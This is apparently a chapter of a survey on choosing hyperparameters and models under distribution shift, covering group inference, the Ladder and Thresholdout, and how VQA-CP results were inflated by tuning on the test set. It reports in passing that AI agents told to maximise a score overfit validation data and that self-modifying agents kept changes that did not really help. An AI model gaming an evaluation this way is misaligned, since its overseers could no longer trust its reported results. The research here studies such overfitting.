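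Selecting by average accuracy can be worse than picking a candidate at random. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, the mean worst-group accuracy over all candidates was 49.6%, five points above the selected model's. On CelebA and BAR, the mean was also higher than the selected model's score for both Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, though some of these differences were small.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB), which adds no hyperparameters and so has a price of 1 by definition. TAB trains a first model and records each training example's loss at every epoch. It splits each class into two clusters by these loss histories, repeats examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains a second model on the result. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 55.9%, the highest of the methods without group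 labels. On CelebA it was only 40.0%, compared with 85.7% for group DRO, which had group labels for training.

### Inferring the groups

Another approach is to guess the group labels and then select by worst-group accuracy as if the guesses were correct. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, assume that the bias shows in an image's visual style, such as its background or texture. Their method, GramClust, works as follows:

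1. Train a network briefly on the class labels.
2. For each image, compute a Gram matrix from the network's features. If $\phi$ has one row per image position and one column per feature channel, the matrix is $\phi^\top\phi$ divided by the number of positions. It records which channels are active together, which captures colours and textures better than layout.
3. Cluster the training images by these matrices. Each combination of cluster and class is a pseudo-group.
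4. Train the classifier with group DRO on the pseudo-groups, assign the validation images to the same clusters, and select hyperparameters by accuracy on the worst pseudo-group.

EVaLS, which Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, uses a trained model's predictions instead. It assumes that an ERM model has already learned the shortcut, so that its errors can be used to identify examples that conflict with the shortcut. The researchers split the validation set in two. They retrain the model's last layer on the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples of each class from one part. On the other part, they run an algorithm called EIIL, which looks for a split into two environments that differ strongly in how the model's predictions relate to the labels. They then divide each environment by class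 to get the inferred groups, and choose $k$ and the other hyperparameters to maximize the worst accuracy among these groups.

A third method, Auto-D3M, infers groups from the training examples that each prediction depends on. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, assume that a neglected group is "data-isolated", meaning that predictions on it depend on different training examples from predictions on the rest. For every validation example, they estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. Within each class, they find the direction in which these lists of influences vary most and split the validation examples along it, putting 35% in the lower-performing group. Finally, they remove the training examples that hurt the worst groups and retrain.

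The table compares each method with a version that had access to true group labels. The figures are worst-group test accuracies, except on COCO-on-Places, where they are accuracies on objects placed on random backgrounds.

| Method | Dataset | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GramClust | Waterbirds | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GramClust | CelebA, hair colour | 80.3% | 77.9% |
| GramClust | COCO-on-Places | 73.2% | 72.4% |
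| EVaLS | Waterbirds | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| EVaLS | CelebA, hair colour | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| EVaLS | UrbanCars | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| Auto-D3M | Waterbirds | 81.0% | 87.2% |
| Auto-D3M | CelebA, hair colour | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| Auto-D3M | CelebA, age | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Auto-D3M | MultiNLI | 75.0% | 76.0% |

Only the EVaLS rows isolate the effect of selection, because the two versions differ only in the groups used to select. Their results differ by at most 1.4 points. GramClust's right-hand column uses hyperparameters that Sagawa and colleagues found for ordinary group DRO, so it doesn't show how well GramClust could have done with hyperparameters chosen using true labels. Auto-D3M also uses the groups to choose which training examples to remove.

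These experiments also used some knowledge of the biases in two other ways, neither of which is available to a developer facing an unknown bias. Roburin and colleagues compared network layers by how well the clusters from each layer matched the true groups, and the layer they used matched best, at 93.4% on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues picked by inspection a direction that separated examples with negation from those without.

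Inference from errors also fails on some datasets. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how much the minority group's share differed between the two inferred environments. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations, but only 0.8 points for the minority class of CivilComments and 1 to 2 points for two classes of MultiNLI. They therefore don't apply EVaLS to those two text datasets. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) instead automatically discovers features that it can write as explicit true-or-false rules, tests them causally, and builds balanced groups from those that pass. A person can read such a rule and judge whether the feature is unwanted, which is much harder with a cluster.

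Inferred groups can work better than true group labels that cover only some of the biases. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two spurious features, only one of which was labelled. When the unlabelled feature agreed with the class 95% of the time, last-layer retraining scored about 35 points lower with the available labels than with labels for both features. EVaLS, which used no group labels, did better than a variant that used the incomplete labels for selection.

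Some more recent label-free results fall further short of methods with labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 63.8% on Waterbirds and 53.8% on CelebA, compared with at least 86.7% and 81.1% for three methods that use group labels. But its method leaves the trained model's weights unchanged, and its Waterbirds network is smaller, so missing labels explain only part of the gap.

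### Adding domain discrepancy to the validation score

When the training data come from several domains, a developer can look for models whose internal features are distributed similarly in all of them. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, select the model with the lowest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{class}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{disc}},$$

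where $L_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the classification loss on the pooled validation data and $L_{\mathrm{disc}}$ measures how far the feature distributions of the training domains differ. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They also exclude models with a very low or high classification loss, keeping those between the 5th and 50th percentiles.

Lyu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about the smallest discrepancy between the training domains and an unseen domain that a model can achieve with a classification loss of at most $\Delta$. This minimum never rises as $\Delta$ grows, because a looser limit on the loss allows more models. They interpret this as a trade-off between low loss and low discrepancy, but under the theorem the minimum could also stay constant, and then there would be no trade-off. The theorem also concerns the discrepancy with the unseen domain, whereas the selection score can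 only measure discrepancies among the training domains.

The new score selected a better model than pooled validation for seven of twelve algorithms on PACS and eight on VLCS. But average accuracy across the twelve changed little, falling from 84.4% to 84.0% on PACS and rising from 78.0% to 78.5% on VLCS.

On the Colored MNIST domain with 90% wrong colours, nine algorithms improved, but the best accuracy was only 15.6%. IRM reached 10.9%, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had obtained 65.2% by selecting with a target sample. Discrepancy helps so little because red and green are equally common in both training domains, so features that encode only colour have identical distributions in both. A model that uses only colour therefore has zero discrepancy, and the penalty does not favour shape.

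### Unlabelled data from the target

Unlabelled target images are often easy to collect, and they show how the inputs have changed. If this is the only change, a developer can correct for it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. It estimates the loss on the target as

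$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs in the training and target data. Validation examples that look typical of the target thus count more. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs may change but the probability of each label for a given input does not.

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026, first published in 2019) presents Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which computes such weights from a network's features and limits the variance that very large weights would cause. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the approach to data where earlier decisions determined which cases have labels, as when a test result exists only for patients whose doctor ordered the test. On intensive-care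 records, its estimate followed the true loss on the target more closely than methods that corrected only for the distribution shift or only for the missing labels.

Spurious correlations usually violate the covariate-shift assumption, and on Colored MNIST importance weighting then fails badly. Colour and shape indicate different labels on 32.5% of the pooled training images and on 70% of the images in the target domain, where colour is wrong 90% of the time. Ideal weights are therefore about 2.15 for the images on which colour and shape disagree and 0.44 for the rest. But the validation labels still come from the training domains, where colour is right on 65% of the disagreeing images. The weighted accuracy estimates are 74% for the colour model and 53% for the shape model, while their true accuracies in the target domain are 10% and 75%.

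Other criteria use only the models' predictions on the target images. One selects the most confident model. On Colored MNIST, a colour model calibrated on the training data is 85% confident about every image and a shape model 75%, so this rule selects the colour model. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) describes ensemble-based validation (EnsV), which averages the predictions of all candidates and selects the model whose predictions are closest to the average. EnsV assumes that the majority is right, so if fifteen of twenty candidates rely on colour, it selects one of the fifteen.

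*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compares several of these criteria. Its figures appear to be the percentage points of accuracy lost by not picking the best candidate. On a shift from realistic images to sketches, ordinary validation on the source data lost 0.5 points, EnsV 0.4 and DEV 4.6. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, ordinary validation lost 9.8 points and EnsV 0.9. Agreement, as used in EnsV, can therefore be very useful when the candidates make different mistakes, while elaborate weighting, as used in DEV, can do worse than ordinary validation.

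Two other recent results provide less evidence about choosing hyperparameters. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its models without target labels and beats competing methods whose models were selected with them, by 12.4% on average on Terra Incognita. But the training methods also differ, so the gain doesn't measure how well the selection worked. *PAS* (2026) introduces a score for choosing the source domain or pretrained model before adaptation begins. The score picked the best source domain in most cases on four image benchmarks.

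### When the intended feature is the easy one

EVaLS, TAB and Just Train Twice all treat examples that are difficult for a model as likely to conflict with the bias. This makes sense if networks learn the spurious feature first or most easily, as they do on Waterbirds.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested this premise with synthetic inputs of +1s and −1s, which let them control the complexity of both features. Some features were staircase functions, based on the sum $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \ldots$, which a network learns term by term. When both features were staircases, the network learned them at the same time, even though the spurious one was simpler, so there was no early stage when the network's errors reflected only the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues conclude that methods that depend on such a stage, including Just Train Twice, can fail completely.

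The order also depends on how noisy the features are. The theory in Zheng, Ye and Zhang's *NeuronTune* (2025), a debiasing method without group labels, assumes that the intended feature is much noisier than the spurious one. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses both cases and finds that ERM is guaranteed to learn useful intended features only when they are less noisy than the spurious ones. In that case there may be little bias to remove, and a method that assumes otherwise can do harm.

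Suppose a warehouse wants to classify tomatoes as ripe or unripe by their colour. Workers record the wrong grade 5% of the time. Each crate also has a sticker with a complicated symbol, which matches the recorded grade 90% of the time, independently of the workers' mistakes. Colour is easier to learn and more accurate, so an ERM model uses it. In a validation set of 1,000 images, the model's predictions differ from the recorded grades on 50, all of which the workers graded incorrectly.

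A developer who assumes these errors reveal a bias puts the 50 misclassified images in one group and the other 950 in another. The colour model scores 0% on the first group, which contains only its errors. A model that uses the stickers scores about 90% on both groups.

| Score | Colour model | Sticker model |
|---|---|---|
| Average validation accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group, inferred from the colour model's errors | 0% | 90% |
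| Worst group, true combinations of grade and sticker | 95% | 0% |
| Another warehouse, where stickers are unrelated to ripeness | 95% | 50% |

Using the inferred groups leads to selecting the model that fails in the next warehouse, when average accuracy would have led to the right one. Just Train Twice would make a similar mistake during training by giving extra weight to the incorrectly graded tomatoes. EIIL's groups need not match the errors exactly, but they come from the same predictions and do not prevent this problem.

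Debiasing can also do harm on real data without a known bias. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on CUB, a task with 200 bird species. Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy from ERM's 74.8% to 69.9%, and worst-class accuracy from 16.7% to 12.2%. TAB lowered average accuracy by less than two points and slightly raised worst-class accuracy.

Inspecting the high-loss examples can help to distinguish mislabelled tomatoes from birds on unusual backgrounds, which the loss alone cannot do. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) find in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that widely used scores for selecting training examples depend largely on spurious features and fail to capture how difficult the intended features are.

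### What unlabelled data can settle

Unlabelled target images can show that the inputs have changed and that two candidates disagree more often than before, but not which candidate is right. On Colored MNIST, the disagreement between colour and shape rises from 32.5% to 70% because colour has become unreliable. But the same images could come from a target in which colour is still right 85% of the time and shape has dropped to 21%. Only the labels would differ, so no rule that uses only the images can select the right model in both cases.

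Group inference has the same limitation. Jain and colleagues note that the problem is unsolvable in theory without any information about the groups, because one can always define a group made up of an imperfect classifier's errors. Inferred groups work when an assumption about the bias is true, for example, that the bias appears in the background style or that the network learns it first. A developer can sometimes justify such an assumption from knowledge of the task, but high accuracy on the inferred groups doesn't confirm it, as the sticker model shows.

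In the Colored MNIST case, a single label on a target image where colour and shape predict different classes would usually identify the better model, because shape predicts the correct class for 96% of such images.

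## How selection becomes tuning to the test

Selecting on labelled target examples can mislead a developer in two ways. The selected model may overfit to the sample, meaning that it scored highest partly because it happened to suit those particular examples. Or it may overfit to the shift, meaning that it really is accurate on the target but relies on a peculiarity of that shift, so its accuracy disappears under others. New examples from the same target expose overfitting to the sample but not to the shift, because they have the same peculiarity.

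### The winner's inflated score

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and make errors independently. On 100 validation examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the highest-scoring candidate appears to have an accuracy of about 78.6%, which is 8.6 points too high.

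All the candidates here are equally good, so choosing among them does no harm, but the winner's score tends to be higher than its true accuracy. The table gives the average inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of candidates and examples.

| Independent candidates | 100 examples | 400 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.6 |

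Scores on small groups suffer most, as in the earlier example with only four minority images.

Real candidates are rarely independent. They usually share an architecture and training data, so they tend to fail on the same images. If the validation sample contains unusually many easy images, all 20 scores rise together. In another sample they would all fall together, so this shared error doesn't favour the winner on average. If any two candidates differ in correctness on a share $d$ of the examples, the average inflation is roughly

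$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $c_k$ is 1.87 for 20 candidates. Independent candidates with 70% accuracy differ on 42% of examples, which gives the 8.6 points above. If they differ on only 10%, the inflation is 4.2 points.

Scoring the winner on 100 new examples removes the inflation, however similar the candidates are. The new examples played no part in the choice, so the winner's expected score on them is 70%. The new estimate is no more precise, though, because its standard error is still 4.6 points.

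### Choices that build on earlier scores

The calculation above assumes that the developer fixes all the candidates in advance. In practice, developers look at the scores, change something and try again, so later candidates depend on what earlier scores revealed about the validation examples. The resulting adaptive overfitting can be much worse than the overfitting from choosing the highest scorer among fixed candidates.

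Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a developer who chooses features with a holdout set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 features of pure random noise and a label chosen by coin flip. The simulated developer then did the following:

1. Measure each feature's correlation with the label in both sets.
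2. Keep the features whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least one standard deviation from zero.
3. Take the features with the strongest training correlations and let each one vote for a class.
4. Measure the accuracy of this vote on the holdout set.

With 500 features, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data of this kind. Each selected feature agrees with the holdout labels slightly too often by chance, and combining 500 features by vote adds up these small advantages. A developer who uses one vetted set both to check individual features and to score the finished model can get an inflated score for the same reason.

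Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competitions that needs no model. The attacker submits random answers to a two-class task, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 500 random submissions, the vote would score about 58%, by a normal approximation. The best single submission would score only about 52%, and both would score 50% on new examples.

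### How large the effect is on ordinary benchmarks

Researchers have found much less adaptive overfitting on long-used benchmarks than in these examples. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) recount in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that a slight shift in the images explains most of the drop and that the models kept their ranking.

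Competitions give similar evidence. The platform Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the test data during a contest and on another part at the end. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study of a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In one contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, Blum and Hardt found that the two scores differed by no more than chance would produce.

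Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they drew a new split of the data, trained 30 models with random hyperparameters, and picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy. They then compared the two models' test accuracies. The table covers the three benchmarks in their main results, with eight architectures on each. MNIST-1D is a small synthetic variant of MNIST, and in MRPC the model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

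| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.21 to 0.29 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.76 to 2.54 points | 41% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.21 to 1.41 points | 13% |

When a run showed no gain, the reason was nearly always that the same model ranked first on both sets. Tuning every architecture on the test set also left the rankings almost unchanged, though on MRPC two adjacent architectures 0.3 points apart swapped places. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the selected CIFAR-10 settings on a separate set of 2,000 images, the gain from tuning on the test set was no longer distinguishable from noise, as expected if it had been due to luck.

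They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. Their experiments support this only for a single search of modest size. Each run compared 30 settings drawn at random, so no setting depended on earlier scores. The experiments also don't measure the overfitting that builds up when many research groups reuse the same test set.

One reason for the small effects is that models trained on the same benchmark make similar predictions, so chance creates only small differences between their scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains that a large number of classes also makes it harder to overfit to a test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer a third explanation, that successful strategies are short lists of familiar choices. They let AI agents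 develop models using validation scores, summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), and gave the summary to a new agent that otherwise had only the training data. The new agents largely matched the original performance, even though summaries that short can hold little information about individual validation examples.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 40% of hyperparameter searches, further tuning on the validation data made the selected model worse. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examines AI agents that repeatedly change themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. With 2,000 evaluation examples and a rule that keeps the best of several versions, nearly 20% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement, although the final system had improved a lot.

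Intent also affects how much selection overfits the validation data. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to that data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared when new agents tried to reproduce them from short summaries.

### Protecting a sample from repeated use

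The simplest protection is to split the vetted examples before any selection, then use one part to choose the model and the other to evaluate the chosen model once. If the set contains several scans of the same patient, they all belong in the same part, because a model that happens to suit one of them will probably suit the others.

If the developer changes the model after seeing the final score, the second part no longer gives an independent estimate either. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends that organisers of repeated benchmark contests keep several test sets and, after each round, reuse that round's test set for validation. This works well but uses up labelled examples, which are scarce when each must come from a shifted distribution.

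#### A fixed number of queries

A developer can also limit how often the validation set is consulted. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each algorithm 20 queries to the target sample, one for each hyperparameter setting. They train every model for the same fixed number of steps and score only the final version, so early stopping on the target is impossible. If researchers could pick the best of 50 checkpoints from each of the 20 runs, they would be choosing among 1,000 models.

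Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that results obtained this way can be too optimistic, because the selection uses target data, or too pessimistic, because 20 settings may not include a good one. They measure final accuracy on target examples that they did not use for selection, so the 65.2% that IRM reached on Colored MNIST with a target sample isn't inflated by picking the setting with the highest score.

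#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, allows many more queries by revealing less in each answer. The developer can see the training data but can reach the holdout set only through the following procedure:

1. For each model that the developer submits, compute its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, report the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
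3. If they differ by more, report the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, stop answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, so the developer can't piece together the labels from many answers. Only queries that fail the comparison, and so reveal overfitting, count toward a limit. The total number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. In the experiment with noise features, a threshold of four points kept the developer from overfitting to the holdout set. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features informative, the procedure still produced a good classifier.

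Thresholdout needs a change before it can protect an OOD validation set. On Colored MNIST, every model that relies on colour would score differently on the training and validation sets, using up the budget because of the shift rather than overfitting. A developer could avoid this by comparing two samples from the target distribution, one freely accessible and one protected by Thresholdout. Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee also holds when the initial estimate doesn't come from the training set.

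Few vetted sets are large enough for Thresholdout's formal guarantee. Even with a budget of one, the theorem requires more than a million holdout examples to keep 20 answers within ten points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose less cautious ones for their experiment. With a few hundred examples, Thresholdout is still a sensible precaution, but it offers no useful guarantee, and a strict limit on queries is easier to apply.

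#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where participants mainly need to know whether they have improved on the best score so far. The organiser fixes a margin, such as one percentage point. If a new submission beats the best published score by more than the margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again. If the best published score is 70%, a submission that scores 70.8% returns 70%, and one that scores 72.3% returns 72%.

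The Ladder defeats the majority-vote attack because random submissions rarely set a new record, and each record makes the next one harder to set. With $k$ submissions and $n$ examples, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, while the Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. In the contest that Blum and Hardt examined, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. Participants with several accounts can weaken the protection, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

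A second version automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference in accuracy between the new model and the previous best. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10 of 100 vetted examples, the margin is about 3.2 percentage points. This would keep a developer from acting on differences that the validation set is too small to measure.

Bertran and colleagues gave their agents only one bit of feedback after each submission, showing whether the model beat the previous best. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible feedback sequences up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, a union bound over these sequences, like the earlier one over candidates, puts every score within 4.7 points of its true value with 95% confidence.

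The Ladder protects less well when a benchmark judges submissions on several criteria. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show that the number of test examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language model benchmarks. When the leaderboard reported each task score for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the attacker's model won on the test set but not on new data in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes such problems. Debiasing research is exposed to the same weakness because it often reports average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy for each group.

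### Overfitting to the shift: the case of VQA-CP

None of these protections helps when the selected model does well because it fits the test domain's particular shift. The reversed-colour model on Colored MNIST, for example, would keep its 90% accuracy on any number of new images from the test domain, and a developer could find it with a single query.

A similar problem arose in research on visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it and picks an answer from a list of more than 1,000. The standard dataset, VQA v2, is strongly biased. For example, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes", so a model can often guess correctly without looking at the image. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors") to penalise models that guess this way. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle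 and colleagues showed what went wrong with VQA-CP.

The makers of VQA-CP rearranged VQA v2 as follows:

1. Assign every question to one of 65 types according to its first few words.
2. Group all examples that share both a question type and an answer, such as "Is there a" questions with the answer "yes".
3. Assign each of these groups at random to the training set or the test set, while making sure that most words in the test questions also occur in training.

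If the "yes" group of a question type goes into the training set and the "no" group into the test set, a model that learned to answer "yes" from the question's first few words will be wrong in the test. But this split also roughly inverts the answer frequencies, so answers that are common for a question type in training are rare for it in the test, and vice versa. A model can therefore do well by avoiding the usual training answer, which requires no more understanding of the image than giving that answer does.

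VQA-CP had no official validation set. Some researchers said they selected on the test set because a random part of the training data would have shared the training bias. Teney and colleagues found that almost all published methods had been selected this way. Many methods also made explicit use of the question types or the way the dataset's creators had split the data. Others may have exploited the inversion without their designers intending it, because selection on the test set favors any setting that does.

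#### What random answers can achieve

To show how easy the benchmark was to exploit, Teney and colleagues built a method that ignores the image. It counts how often each answer occurs for each question type in training, then picks an answer at random with probabilities inversely proportional to these frequencies. If 90% of the training answers for a type are "yes" and 10% are "no", the method answers "no" 90% of the time. On a test set with the opposite frequencies, it would be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

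On the actual yes/no questions in the test set, it scored 83.3%. The highest score among the published methods compared was 72.8%. Answers drawn at random according to their original training frequencies scored 25.9%.

The second method takes an ordinary trained model and prevents it from giving its highest-scoring answer. This raised accuracy on yes/no test questions from 43.0% to 82.4%, but lowered overall accuracy on in-distribution questions from 64.7% to 30.9%.

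#### The random-image penalty

The third method resembles serious debiasing methods. For every training question, Teney and colleagues added a copy paired with a random image. The penalty on the copy is the probability the model gives the original correct answer, multiplied by a weight. A random image provides no evidence for that answer, so a model that relies on the question alone gets a high penalty. But with a large weight, the model learns to avoid answers that were common in training, which raises its test score on VQA-CP.

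The table gives accuracies in per cent. The in-distribution column uses 8,000 examples that Teney and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training data. The last column shows the in-distribution accuracy of a new model trained with the same method on VQA v2.

| Method | In-distribution | OOD test, all | OOD test, yes/no | OOD test, number | OOD test, other | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
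| Ordinary training | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| Penalty weight 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 57.2 |

A researcher who selects by overall test accuracy picks a weight of 12 and reports a gain of 16.6 points over ordinary training. Almost all of this gain comes from yes/no and number questions, on which random guessing at inverted answer frequencies also scores well. On the remaining questions, where guessing hardly ever works, the gain is only about 0.2 points. Increasing the weight from 5 to 12 lowers accuracy on these remaining questions and reduces in-distribution accuracy by a further five points.

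The penalty does seem to have some real benefit. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on the "other" questions, a weight of 4 raised OOD accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 59.1% to 56.9%. This trade-off is modest, and the OOD gain is much smaller than the improvement in the overall test score.

#### Why the usual check hid the loss

Researchers checked that their methods still worked on ordinary data by training a new model on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common in its training data. With so little imbalance to invert, the penalty does much less damage. The new model loses only 2.7 points with a weight of 12, whereas the model trained on VQA-CP loses 10.5 points on in-distribution data. The published OOD and in-distribution scores therefore came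 from two different models.

### Whether the reassuring evidence carries over

Fregonara and colleagues drew the validation and test data for each run from the same pool. The best model on one set was often the best on the other, which kept the gain from tuning on the test set small. Under a distribution shift, the best model may differ between the two sets. Teney and colleagues argue that this increases the risk of adaptive overfitting, since the best hyperparameters for the test set may be very different from those for the training data. VQA-CP supports their argument, but it is one benchmark with an unusually regular shift.

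How much tuning overfits to the test sample probably depends on the candidates. If some use colour and others use shape, their scores differ so much that luck hardly matters. If all of them already use the intended feature, luck can matter more than on an ordinary benchmark, because the worst group is often tiny. Suppose a researcher compares 20 equally good settings on the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, and any two of the resulting models disagree on 10% of these images. The best score will be about 3.1 points too high on average. That is larger than the differences between last-layer retraining, Spread Spurious Attribute and group DRO in the earlier comparison of methods, where they were within 1.5 points of one another on CelebA. CelebA, Waterbirds and Colored MNIST also lack the protection that comes from having many classes, since each has only two.

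Rankings may also be less stable on a shifted benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set raised every architecture's score by a similar amount, so the order stayed the same. When the benchmark is shifted, the gain depends on whether a method has a setting that can exploit the shift. The random-image penalty has such a setting, unlike ordinary training. On Colored MNIST, selecting on a target sample helped IRM much more than ERM, but this doesn't show how the selected models would perform if the colours changed differently.

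### Testing for overfitting to the shift

One check is to measure the in-distribution accuracy of the same trained model that produced the OOD score, without retraining it or changing any hyperparameters. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 random VQA-CP training examples for this. The check is easy to run because labelled in-distribution data are usually plentiful.

A drop in in-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that a model exploits the shift, because a model that stops using a spurious feature also loses accuracy where that feature works. The size of the drop is more informative, since a model that ignores the feature should do about as well in distribution as the intended feature allows, while a model that uses it in reverse should do much worse. On the pooled training domains of Colored MNIST, the shape model would score 75% and the reversed-colour model only 15%.

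A second test set with a different shift is the more direct check. With randomly coloured digits, the shape model still scores 75% and the reversed-colour model falls to 50%. For VQA-CP, a second split could leave the answer frequencies unchanged and change which objects appear together in the images. Teney and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include several splits, from no shift to an extreme one, and vary both the kind and strength of bias. They also suggest counterfactual examples, which change the image or question slightly so that the correct answer changes.

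The second test set has to stay out of model selection. If a developer tries settings until both OOD scores look good, the selected model may suit those two shifts and no others. A developer with only one kind of shifted data can still check where the gain comes from, for example by comparing results across question types in VQA-CP. If most of the gain comes from examples that a method can get right without the intended feature, that is a warning sign.

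## What a result may claim, and how to report it

Suppose a debiasing method scores 72% on a shifted test set. If its developers chose the hyperparameters using ordinary validation data, the score is evidence that the method can cope with a shift they had no examples of. If they used labelled images from the test distribution, the score is evidence only about that distribution. Researchers disagree about whether it is legitimate to choose hyperparameters using such images.

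### The argument against

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues take the strict view. Their argument about VQA-CP, the visual question answering benchmark, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An OOD benchmark simulates a situation in which nobody knows the distribution of the test data.
2. In that situation, a developer has no labelled examples from the test distribution and so can't use them to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training.
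3. A score that depends on such examples therefore doesn't show how well the method would work in the situation that the benchmark simulates.

VQA-CP has no OOD validation set, but Teney and colleagues point out that some researchers avoided tuning on the test set by holding out part of the training data. These researchers found the held-out data suitable for tuning hyperparameters or for early stopping, even though it could not predict OOD accuracy.

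Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, present ten OOD benchmarks for time series, such as brain recordings and sign-language videos. They too hold that selecting a model by querying the test domain is never valid in practice. But they still do it in some experiments, because a researcher may want to study how to produce a model that ignores a spurious feature separately from how to identify that model without shifted data.

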